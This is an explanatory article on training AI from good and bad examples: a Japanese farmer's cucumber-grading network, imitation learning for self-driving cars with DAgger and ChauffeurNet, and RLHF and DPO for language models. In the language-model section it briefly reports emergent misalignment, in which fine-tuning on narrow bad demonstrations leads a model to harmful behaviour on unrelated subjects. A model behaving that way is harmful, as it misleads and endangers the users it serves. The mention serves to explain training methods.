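# Training AI on examples of good and bad outputs, and controlling what the trained system is later used for

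## How does a system learn a task from labelled examples?

Supervised learning is a way to get a computer to perform a task without writing out the rules. Developers collect examples of the task, each paired with the right answer, called its label, and adjust a program step by step until its outputs match the labels. An example might be a photograph of a cucumber labelled "grade A", or a few seconds of road video labelled with what a human driver did at the wheel. Machines that grade fruit and vegetables learn this way, as do many driving systems. Companies that build chatbots use related methods to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions.

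Learning from labelled examples suits tasks that people can do but cannot describe. Because nobody wrote down the rule the program follows, the examples show only what it should do in the cases they cover, and the developer has to test it to find out what it does in others. Other people can also often use the finished program, or train it further, for a job its developer never considered. Both difficulties are easier to follow in a small case, and one of the best documented comes from a Japanese vegetable farm in 2016.

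### A cucumber sorter in Shizuoka

Makoto Koike was a systems engineer at a car parts maker before he joined his parents' cucumber farm in Shizuoka prefecture in 2015. The farm covers only about 0.4 hectares but ships more than 500 kilograms on busy days. As Koike (2017) wrote in *農家と人工知能* ("Farmers and artificial intelligence"), his mother had sorted the crop by hand for over thirty years. She sorted each cucumber into one of nine grades by its length, thickness, curve, colour and gloss, and any damage or disease. At the peak of the harvest this took her up to eight hours a day, according to Sato (2016), in *How a Japanese cucumber farmer is using deep learning and TensorFlow*, an article for Google's cloud business. The skill took months to learn, so the family could not simply hire part-time help for the busiest weeks.

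Koike got the idea of automating the work from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which had beaten one of the world's best players. He used TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that Google had just released for free, and started from one of its sample programs, "Deep MNIST for Experts", which reads handwritten digits. He reasoned that a program able to recognise a 5 might also recognise a grade M cucumber. He changed the parts that depended on the size of the picture and the number of categories, and left most of the rest alone.

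Sato's Japanese version of the article, *キュウリ農家とディープラーニングをつなぐ TensorFlow* (2016), describes how Koike stood beside his mother and took photographs while she sorted cucumbers. After two to three months he had about 7,000 pictures to train on, each labelled with the grade she had given.

### What training does

The core of the sorter is a model, a long formula that turns an input into an output and contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. The input is a picture of 80 by 80 pixels with three colour values for each pixel, or 19,200 numbers. The output is a probability for each grade. Before training, the parameters have arbitrary values, so the probabilities are useless. Training changes only the parameters.

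Knowing which way to change the model's parameters requires a number, called the loss, that measures how far the output is from the label. The usual choice for sorting into categories is cross-entropy. *RGB Color Space-Enhanced Training Data Generation for Cucumber Classification* (Hoshino, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) used it for a more recent cucumber grader. Cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct grade. If Koike's mother called a cucumber M and the model gives M a probability of 0.7, the loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. If the model gives M only 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct grade a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

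Training then has a simple objective. Given N pictures x₁ to x_N with labels y₁ to y_N, find the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/N) × Σᵢ −ln p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to the correct grade of picture i.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, because no one can calculate the best parameter values for a large network directly. For each parameter, the training program uses calculus to find the slope, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The program shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the slopes, and repeats.

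One step can be done by hand. The last layer of the network produces a score for each grade and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. With cross-entropy, the slope for each score is the probability of that grade, minus 1 if the grade is the correct one. Take the bad case above: the model gives 0.1 to M, 0.7 to the neighbouring grade L, and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other seven grades. The slope for M is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 and the slope for L is 0.7. With a step size of 0.5, the score for M goes up by 0.45, the score for L goes down by 0.35, and the rest hardly move. Converted back, the probability of M is now 0.19, and the loss has fallen from 2.30 to 1.69. (In a real network the scores are not free to move by themselves. They depend on the parameters, so the same calculation runs backwards through the layers and gives every parameter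 its own slope.)

The network uses the same parameters for every picture, so a step that improves its result on one cucumber can worsen its result on another. Training therefore goes through the collection many times. Training the 2016 cucumber network took two to three days on an ordinary desktop computer. *Development of Melon Grading System Using Similarity Measure of Local Image Features* (Koike, Hirahara and colleagues, 2023) describes a melon grader that Koike built later. Its training used 32 examples at a time, began with a step size of 0.001 and made 250 passes through the collection.

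A low loss on the training pictures is weak evidence that a model has learned the task, because a large enough network can fit the quirks of each picture, which engineers call overfitting. The standard check is a held-out test, in which the developer keeps some examples from the same collection out of training and counts how often the model agrees with their labels. According to Sato, Koike's sorter was right on more than 95% of such pictures. Koike later gave a lower figure for the same machine, 91.6% on 1,500 held-out sets of images, in *農業における深層学習の活用* ("Using deep learning in agriculture"), his 2018 slides for SWEST, a Japanese workshop on embedded systems. Either figure would be high for a sorter built with borrowed code and one season's photographs.

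### Where the task gets its definition

No one defines a good cucumber in this procedure. The loss measures only agreement with the labels, so the content of the task comes entirely from choices people make before training starts.

One choice is the list of categories. Japan had no common standard for grading cucumbers, and Koike explained that each farm or shipping association had its own view of what counted as top quality. His parents took pride in vivid colour and in prickles sharp enough to feel, and they used nine grades. The farm cooperative whose grades Hoshino and colleagues used has seven, which combine three degrees of curvature with up to three sizes and do not depend on prickles. A model that reproduced the Koike family's sorting perfectly would therefore be a poor grader for that cooperative, even with no fault in the model or its training.

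The pictures matter as much as the categories. At 80 by 80 pixels, the sorter could use length, shape and crookedness, but Koike told Sato that it could not detect colour, texture, scratches or prickles. Koike's mother took all of these into account when grading, so her labels reflected differences that the pictures didn't show. If two cucumbers looked the same at that resolution but she had marked one down for a scratch, the model could at best divide its probability between the two grades. Koike expected sharper pictures to help a great deal, but they would also have made training much slower on his computer.

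The person who labels the examples can also be inconsistent. In the melon study by Koike and colleagues, one experienced grower sorted melons into four grades, which became the labels. When the grower later judged melons from the same collection again, this time from video and after some practice with the format, the new grades matched the old ones in 84.6% of cases. The best version of the model reached 82.1% accuracy. Judging from video may explain some of the grower's inconsistency, but when labels vary this much, it is hard to say what a few more points of accuracy would mean. Graders also disagree with one another. Koike and colleagues cite an older study of persimmon sorting in which meetings to align the graders' standards worked for a while, but the graders then drifted back to their own.

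### From the test pictures to the garage

In real use, the sorter's accuracy fell to about 70%. According to Sato's Japanese article, this figure came from cucumber pictures taken after the original collection. At the time, Koike suspected that the system had overfitted because there were too few training images.

That explanation does not fit well with the held-out test. If the network had merely memorised its 7,000 pictures, it should have done badly on the held-out ones too, unless those were close copies of training pictures. Two years later Koike gave a more concrete explanation. The family sorted in a garage, where the light changed through the day. In the morning, accuracy dropped from around 90% to around 70%. When low sun came in from the west, the machine became unusable. Dirt built up on the equipment and lowered accuracy further. The training and held-out pictures all came from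 the same purpose-built stand, which had its own lamps, so the test could not reveal any of these problems.

The general name for the problem is distribution shift: a difference between the examples a model was trained on and the cases it meets in use. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that there is no such difference, and a held-out test inherits the assumption. (Other ways in which a high test score can mislead belong to the question of testing for unplanned uses.)

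The harvest calendar produced a subtler shift. Fruit is thick early in a harvest and more slender later. Skilled sorters adjust their standards to match, so a cucumber that would normally be graded B may count as an M in the first weeks. The same picture therefore has two different correct labels depending on the date, and more pictures would not help unless the model also received information about the season. For his third machine, Koike trained the model on fruit from the normal part of the season and added two knobs that let the user correct for the time of year by scaling the length and thickness the model received by up to 20% either way.

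Koike's slides contain enough figures to compare the three machines.

| Prototype | Images collected | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: one webcam, white card as background | 2,475 | about 80% | not in use |
| Second: three cameras, own lighting | 8,500 sets of three | 91.6% | about 70% in the morning |
| Third: table with backlight, fewer cameras | 36,000 | 79.4% | 73.3% on 851 cucumbers |

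The third machine was trained on more than four times as many examples as the second but had a lower test score. Koike attributed this to its having fewer cameras. He had also reduced the resolution so that a cheap single-board computer could process the images fast enough. Yet the machine did slightly better in the garage, and the family used it for real work. By then he had given up on full automation. The machine suggested grades and a person sorted, about 1.4 times as fast as before but still slower than an expert. He warned that moving the camera meant photographing everything again, and that planting a different variety might mean starting over.

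### Produce graders in 2025 and 2026

In 2016, the news site Quartz reported that Koike's sorting software could sort mushrooms, cabbage "or anything else". The program could be reused for other tasks, and Koike had himself borrowed it from digit reading, but its parameters came entirely from training on 7,000 photographs of one farm's cucumbers. A mushroom grower at the time would have had to collect and label new pictures and train the system from the beginning.

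Many later graders also reuse parameters. Their developers start with a model that has been through pretraining, a long first round of training on broad data, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for the task. Koike's melon grader was pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs of all sorts of things. It reached its 82.1% with 92 melons per grade, 368 in all. Edges, textures and outlines help in recognising almost anything, so a network that has learned to pick them out needs fewer melons to learn the grades.

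Pretraining has not solved the problems with grading standards or the garage light. Hoshino and colleagues used 631 training images of cucumbers and got 79.1% agreement with farmers' grades, in a test that used 70 images. That is close to the test score of Koike's third machine, which used far more training images but sorted cucumbers into two more grades. Scores are far higher on simpler tasks, and they can drop only slightly between test images and real use. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Postharvest Fruit Grading Technologies and Equipment*, review a low-cost fruit classification system that scored 99.2% on test images of apples and 96.7% on real apples in live operation. For bananas, it scored 98.6% and 93.8%.

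A trained system finds it harder to judge a new variety. *Cross-level attention and lightweight feature extraction for improved tomato ripeness detection* describes a tomato detector from October 2026 that scored 0.946 on the variety it was trained on and 0.808 on cherry tomatoes, which were not in its training. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines finding the fruit with judging its ripeness. The drop is considerable, but the detector was still of some use. Koike expected less of his own machine if he changed varieties.

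How much performance a model loses on examples unlike its training data depends heavily on the method. In *Early Apple Bruise Detection via Discrete Hyperspectral Signatures with SHAP-Guided Feature Selection*, from May 2026, several models trained only on Fuji apples had to mark the bruises on another cultivar, using images that record many wavelengths of light. They were scored on overlap, which is the area shared by the marked bruise and the real bruise, divided by the total area the two cover. All the models did worse than on Fuji apples, but the newest scored 0.77, while two older methods scored 0.40 and 0.17.

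Even when a model has been trained on a variety, it can misidentify the fruit if its condition changes. In *Enhancing Cross-Grade Generalization in Banana Variety Classification*, Kataruka, Muzammila and colleagues (2026) used nearly 32,000 pictures of three banana varieties in three quality grades, from heavily blemished to premium. They trained models to name the variety on two of the grades and tested them on the third, rotating through all three. Their best model, pretrained on ImageNet, averaged 81.25% accuracy, while guessing would get a third right. It still misnamed nearly one banana in five when only the amount of blemishing changed.

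There is less evidence for new seasons. Xu and Lu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Computer Vision for Food Inspection*, discuss a study that developed models on 96 apple samples from 2023 and tested them on 48 from 2024. The models accounted for roughly 78% to 84% of the variation in vitamin C, soluble solids and soluble protein. That is a respectable result, but the cultivars, growing regions and laboratory system were the same in both years. Other models have needed adjustment between harvests. Hu and colleagues describe a correction for apple-ripeness models that cut the error by 52% on fruit from 2020 and by 32% on fruit from 2021, which gives an idea of how much accuracy the uncorrected models had lost.

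The problem from Koike's garage recurs on an industrial scale when a model is moved to a new place. *A Two-Stage Detection-Tracking Framework for Stable Apple Quality Inspection* (2026) points out that models trained in orchards often do worse in packing plants, where the lighting, the background, and the arrangement and motion of the fruit all differ. Hu and colleagues conclude from such findings that nobody should describe a grading model as transferable before testing it on a cultivar, site, season or production batch that was not in its training data. The tomato and apple-bruise models have each passed one such test, on one new kind of fruit.

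Better cameras and more varied pictures should narrow these gaps, but they won't help when a farm grades by different rules, because the same picture then has a different correct grade. Hoshino and colleagues therefore propose a separate model for each cooperative, trained on labels from its own farmers. They leave it to later work to find out whether starting from one region's model would make it easier to train a model for another.

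## Why is copying good drivers not enough to teach driving?

In imitation learning, a model learns a task from recordings of someone doing it, called demonstrations. Training works as it did for the cucumbers, with camera images as the inputs and the human driver's steering as the labels. Producing the labels takes very little work, because someone only has to drive instead of sorting pictures.

### Early cars that learned to steer

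An early example is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes instead of copying a person, because Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, judged that it would be too hard to photograph enough real roads. Each scene's label was the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. On new artificial scenes, the network chose within two steps of the correct direction, on a scale of 45, about 90% of the time. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

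A later version did learn from a human driver, from only about five minutes of driving. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described two problems with this. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings never showed how to get back there after a mistake. On a long straight stretch, the network could also lose what it had learned about curves.

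To deal with the first problem, Pomerleau used software to shift each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 25 centimetres. The copies looked like pictures from a van that had strayed, and he corrected the steering label for each one so that the network would learn to steer back. He also kept a changing set of 200 road scenes for training, so that a straight stretch could not dominate the examples. The van then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed, although Pomerleau trained a separate network for each kind of road.

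Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia returned to the idea with far more data and computing power in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They recorded about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, and trained a network with 250,000 parameters to turn a camera image directly into a steering command. Steering is a number rather than a category, so their loss was the squared difference between the network's command and the driver's. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane. Like Pomerleau, they added shifted and rotated images, labeled with steering commands that would bring the car back on course within two seconds.

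On a typical drive between two New Jersey towns, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. In simulation, Bojarski and colleagues counted each human takeover as six seconds of human driving. At that rate, 98% still means one takeover every five minutes, though the car also drove ten miles of the Garden State Parkway without any.

### How small mistakes grow

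When a car steers slightly too far to the left, its next camera image shows the road from that position. Good drivers are rarely there, so the model has few examples of what to do and is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything in its training data. This is distribution shift again, but here the model's own outputs cause it. A cucumber-grading machine doesn't have this problem, because misjudging one cucumber doesn't change the next.

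Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how bad this can get. Divide a drive into T steps and give each step a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the imitator's error rate, which is the average chance that it acts differently from the expert in the situations the expert gets into. For plain imitation:

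total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T² × ε

The square comes from multiplying two things that both grow with the length of the drive. A longer drive gives the imitator more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps that can go badly afterwards.

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, which is 20 seconds of driving at five decisions a second, the bound T²ε is 100² × 0.01 = 100. The total penalty for the drive can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing about a model that agrees with the expert 99% of the time, even over 20 seconds.

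The worst case requires an odd imitator that always goes wrong on the first step and never gets back on course, but would have made no mistakes on the other 99 steps if it had started correctly. A more ordinary imitator, with a 1% chance of going wrong at every step and no ability to recover, would spend about 37 of the 100 steps off course on average. If each mistake affected only one step, as in grading, the average would be 1.

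### Labels for the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developer first trains a model on examples of the expert's driving, then lets the model drive and records the situations it gets into. The expert labels each situation with what they would have done. The developer adds these labeled situations to the examples, trains a new model on the full set, and repeats the process. Over several rounds, the examples come to cover the situations the model actually gets into.

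If a model's error rate is low in the situations it reaches by itself, a better bound applies:

total cost ≤ expert's total cost + u × T × ε

Now ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately. If a wrong action adds one bad step, u is 1, and an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds at most 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If getting back on course takes five bad steps, u is 5, and the same error rate adds at most 5.

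The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u is close to T and the advantage disappears. The new ε may also be higher than the old one, because the learner encounters more varied situations than an expert does. DAgger reaches the bound only up to an added constant, after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Simple linear models can meet that condition, but large neural networks generally don't.

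Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A plain imitator kept falling off. More laps from the human expert did not help, because they were all very similar and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In a Super Mario game, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so it had never shown how to get unstuck.

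Labeling a half-trained model's mistakes requires letting it make them, which is harmless when it falls off a track in a game but could hurt people on a real road.

### Making bad examples out of good ones

At Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale looked for a way to get such examples without that risk (*ChauffeurNet*, 2018). They had about 60 days of recorded expert driving. Other software gave their model a drawing of the scene from above, with the road, the traffic lights and other vehicles marked. This made the task easier than Nvidia's, because the model did not have to interpret camera images. Even so, a model trained by imitation alone would get stuck behind a parked car or run into it.

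Bansal and colleagues therefore altered some of the recorded paths. They moved the middle of a path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car's heading by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the new point to the original endpoint. The second half of each altered path shows how to get back on course. Bansal and colleagues kept the altered paths that left the road or went through another vehicle, because the real recordings contained no collisions.

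A model that simply imitated such paths would learn to crash. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues added penalties to the loss whenever the model's planned position overlapped with another vehicle or with ground off the road. The bad examples were useful because these penalties identified what was wrong with them. Each altered example had a tenth of the weight of a real one. In the final version, they also switched off the imitation part of the loss for a random half of the examples, so the penalties applied there without the model also being trained to match the recorded path.

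They then compared versions of the model in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. When the car started out of position on the approach to a curve, the model trained by imitation alone never recovered. Adding the altered paths let it recover in the half of cases with lower starting speeds, and the final version recovered in every case. In the test with a parked car, the final version collided in 10% of cases and the others in about half.

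The final version was not better at everything. When it came up fast behind a slow car, it sometimes tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. It drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software.

They also ran the equivalent of a held-out test, measuring how far each model's planned path was from the human's on 10,000 recorded examples. The imitation-only model scored better than the final version, although it drove much worse. Engineers call this test "open-loop" because the model's outputs have no effect on what comes next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, and its mistakes carry over into the next step.

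### When more input makes driving worse

ChauffeurNet's inputs included the car's own recent movement. This is useful, but in recordings of a good driver it also reveals what the driver will do next. A driver approaching a stop sign is already slowing down, so a model can match the recordings without using the sign, by continuing to slow down whenever the car is slowing. When such a model drives by itself, nothing prompts it to start braking. Bansal and colleagues hid the past movement in half of the training examples, which forced the model to rely on other cues.

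This problem is called causal confusion, in which the model mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It would match the recordings very well but be useless on the road. If the dashboard were covered, the same model would have to learn to brake for pedestrians.

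De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an experiment that other researchers ran in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two models had the same design, but only one received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Error measure on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
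| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with more information did better on the recordings but worse on every measure that mattered on the road. The difference in collisions is less certain than the others because the counts varied a lot between runs. In their own tests, de Haan and colleagues added a marker showing the player's previous action to the screen in simple video games. In the table-tennis game Pong, the model that could see the marker predicted the expert's moves more accurately but scored fewer points.

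The proposed remedy is to train one network with many different combinations of inputs hidden, then find out which combination works. The developer can let the model act and measure how well it does, or ask an expert about the situations where the model's actions differ most between combinations. Both methods require information that the recordings do not contain.

Researchers still disagree about why copying good drivers is not enough. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions earlier work that rejects the causal explanation and attributes the failure to distribution shift from the model's own actions. Under either explanation, a driving model that receives the car's speed may still learn that a stopped car stays stopped. The paper describes a series of separate fixes, none shown to work on another case, and calls DAgger general but expensive.

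### Driving systems in 2025 and 2026

Many developers now treat imitation as the first stage of training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) review the methods that follow it in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Some build on DAgger, in which a stronger model labels the situations the learner reaches. Others use preference pairs, which are two possible paths for the same scene with one marked as better. One research system builds its pairs from moments when a human driver had to take over.

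A third method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out actions, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score can include qualities that a comparison with one recorded path leaves out. Yang and colleagues give the example of two paths equally far from the human driver's, one smooth and the other full of hard braking.

Reinforcement learning needs a place where the model can make mistakes safely, usually a simulator. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) points out that recorded traffic is of limited use for this, because the other cars move exactly as they did in the recording, whatever the model does. In a closed-loop simulation, the other cars react to the model's driving.

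Waymo trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in such a simulator, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A second model, called the Critic, judges the driving and also searches records from Waymo's driverless cars for poor driving. Waymo then generates a better alternative for each case and trains on it, which is close to DAgger with software in place of the human expert. The company once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its cars have now covered far more miles without a driver than with one. Each car also runs a separate check on every path the driving model proposes, so safety does not depend on the training alone.

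Nvidia trains its newer models in a similar order. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that plans a path and writes out reasons for its driving decisions. Nvidia trained it first on labelled examples and then with reinforcement learning. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often than a model that only planned paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters. The comparison model did not write out reasons, so the gain cannot all be credited to reinforcement learning. Better training methods have not reduced the need for recordings. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) reports that a later model in the series, Alpamayo 2, used roughly 115,000 hours of driving data, about 1,600 times what Nvidia used in 2016.

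One reason to keep using expert labels is the amount of computation that simulation requires. Reinforcement learning takes a very large number of trial steps, and for a model that drives from camera images, the simulator has to draw the scene at every step. *OPTED* (2026) reduces this computation by using a teacher that works without the drawn images and supplies labels for the camera-based model. Other developers replace the conventional simulator with a world model, a network that generates what the cameras would show after each action. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes one for training and testing driving models, but so far the only evidence from real roads is favourable impressions from the developer's own test drivers.

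Gaps left by imitation can remain after reinforcement learning. *AXE* (2026) describes a system, entered in a simulated driving challenge, that learned by imitation and then practised in 1,761 simulated scenes. The system chooses from 8,192 paths drawn from recorded driving, so it cannot make a tight U-turn. It can also drive through a red light, because the labels for its planner did not include the state of the traffic lights.

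### New cities and new vehicles

Koike expected that he might have to start again if his family planted a different cucumber, but driving models now carry over to new places much better. The British company Wayve took one model to 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days without retraining it, according to Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025). Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of the cities, and only sparse data from other companies for another 47%. By 2026 the count had passed 500, according to a company statement published by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor.

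These drives show that the model can cope with unfamiliar streets, but not how often it fails there. A person supervised all the driving in the first 90 cities, more than 10,000 hours in total, and Wayve's account does not include how often that person had to step in.

Some local data still seems to help. The trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Wayve found its British-trained model drove nearly as well in the United States as in Britain after training on 500 hours of American driving. The model had to handle right turns on red lights, among other things.

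Waymo has to prepare more carefully for each city because its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026) explained in April that its staff had driven tens of thousands of miles in London by hand, and that it had trained its model in a simulated London, before its cars began driving themselves there with specialists ready to take over. The cars also use detailed maps. By September 2026 the company was running driverless cars in 15 cities but was still testing in Tokyo, where it hoped to carry its first public passengers without a driver in 2027, according to Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* (2026).

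There is less evidence about moving a model to a different vehicle. Cameras sit at different heights and angles, and a truck does not respond to steering like a car. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, says that a new vehicle has historically required extensive data collection, retraining and testing, and that it designed its system to avoid this. Wayve trains its model on data from a wide range of vehicles, according to a statement published by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, and Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the model had already adapted to different vehicles in Britain. These are the companies' own accounts of their products, which are weaker evidence than measured results from the same model in two vehicles.

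## How are good and bad answers used to train a language model?

Koike's sorter needed pictures of both straight and crooked cucumbers because its job was to recognise both. When developers train a language model, the good and bad examples are outputs, and the model should learn to write the bad ones less often. The loss used to train the cucumber sorter can't do this, because it can only make the output in an example more likely.

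A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining on a huge amount of text sets the probabilities, and that text includes many bad answers.

Removing all the bad examples from the pretraining text would not solve the problem. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should be able to explain the misconception, but it should not state it as fact half the time. Filtering the pretraining text can even make a model worse. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), sufficiently large models that trained for long enough did better when trained on an unfiltered collection of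 text than on filtered versions of it. Developers therefore do most of their work on a model's answers after pretraining.

### Learning from good answers

The simplest method is fine-tuning on demonstrations, which here are prompts paired with good responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as training with a next-token loss, which is the cross-entropy from the cucumber sorter applied to each word of the response in turn. For a prompt x and a response made up of the words y₁ to y_T:

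loss = −Σₜ ln p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the demonstration is "It is Canberra". The model gives "It" a probability of 0.5, then "is" 0.8, then "Canberra" 0.3. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.20 = 2.12 (with rounding), and each training step raises all three probabilities. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so "Sydney" becomes less likely as "Canberra" becomes more likely, even though nothing in the example marks "Sydney" as a mistake.

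This procedure leaves out bad answers, because training a model on a bad answer as a demonstration would make it more likely to give that answer. A narrow set of bad demonstrations can also cause harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Adding a note that the answer is wrong may not be enough, because the model could learn the answer without the warning. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) cites a finding by Mayne and colleagues from the same year that models can fail to learn negations in their training data.

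### Learning from pairs

People often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one. A preference pair records such a choice between two answers to the same prompt. The training data then includes the bad answer, labelled as the worse of the two.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses these pairs in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, often a copy of the language model modified to output a single score for an answer. They assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the recorded judgements. In the second stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them,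 and reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model is accurate. It also helps stop the language model from producing the same few high-scoring answers every time.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model and without generating new answers during training. Their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, starts from the model that RLHF would ideally produce. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty, that ideal model gives each answer the probability

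p(y | x) = p_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where p_start is the probability under the starting model. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so calculating it is impractical. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × ln[p(y | x) / p_start(y | x)] + β × ln Z(x)

Only the difference between two rewards matters when comparing two answers, and the term with Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the log-ratio of each answer, ln[p(y | x) / p_start(y | x)], which measures how much more or less likely the answer has become since the start of training. The loss for one pair is then:

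loss = −ln σ(β × (log-ratio of the better answer − log-ratio of the worse answer))

For example, β might be 0.1, with a log-ratio of +2 for the better answer and −3 for the worse one. The better answer is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was before training, and the worse one is about a twentieth as likely. The log-ratios differ by 5, and multiplying by β gives a margin of 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.622, so the loss is −ln 0.622, or about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69.

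Each training step makes the better answer more probable and the worse answer less probable. The change is scaled by a weight, which is larger the more badly the model orders the pair. A margin of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.38, while a margin of −0.5, which means the model has the answers the wrong way round, gives 0.62. This weighting appears to be important, because the model's output could break down when Rafailov and colleagues left it out.

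The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a loss of 0.47, although the better answer is then only about a third as likely as it was at the start. A model can therefore reach a low loss on its training pairs while becoming less likely to write the better answers, if answers outside those pairs become more likely.

### Who writes and ranks the answers

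OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern for training chatbots. People wrote most of the demonstrations and ranked most of the answers, and OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to de la Fuente and Conmy, LIMA showed a year later that a small, carefully chosen set of demonstrations can strongly shape how a model follows instructions.

Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who both worked on the Olmo 3 models at the Allen Institute for AI, discussed published training methods in Interconnects' 2026 podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Lambert thought that developers now use few demonstrations written by people. He thought that they probably still used some human judgements, but that models supplied more of the preference data than people did.

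Olmo 3 is a good example because its developers documented its training in detail. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), they fine-tuned the smaller of its two reasoning models on about 2.27 million demonstrations. The prompts came from collections of mathematics problems, programming tasks and real conversations with chatbots, among other sources. Other language models, mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the responses. For many programming tasks, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 answers, and the developers kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. They also used programs to check whether answers followed precise instructions in the prompt.

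The developers then filtered out responses with unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition or mentions of other AI companies. They also removed some prompts that were no use to the model, such as requests to generate images.

Choosing the mixture involved trade-offs. In a smaller trial, adding demonstrations of following precise instructions raised the score on an instruction-following test from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered the score on a programming test from 35.4 to 25.0. This curation is also expensive. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) notes that developers have to generate long answers with strong models and then filter them, often with more language models. It also cites evidence that adding examples without proper curation can make a model worse.

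For about half of the preference pairs used to train Olmo 3's chat version, Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, wrote the answer marked as better, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the one marked as worse. Nobody compared the two answers; the developers assumed that the larger model's would usually be better. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of models.

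The last stage was reinforcement learning. One program compared the model's mathematical answers with known solutions, another ran the model's code against tests, and a language model scored open-ended conversation.

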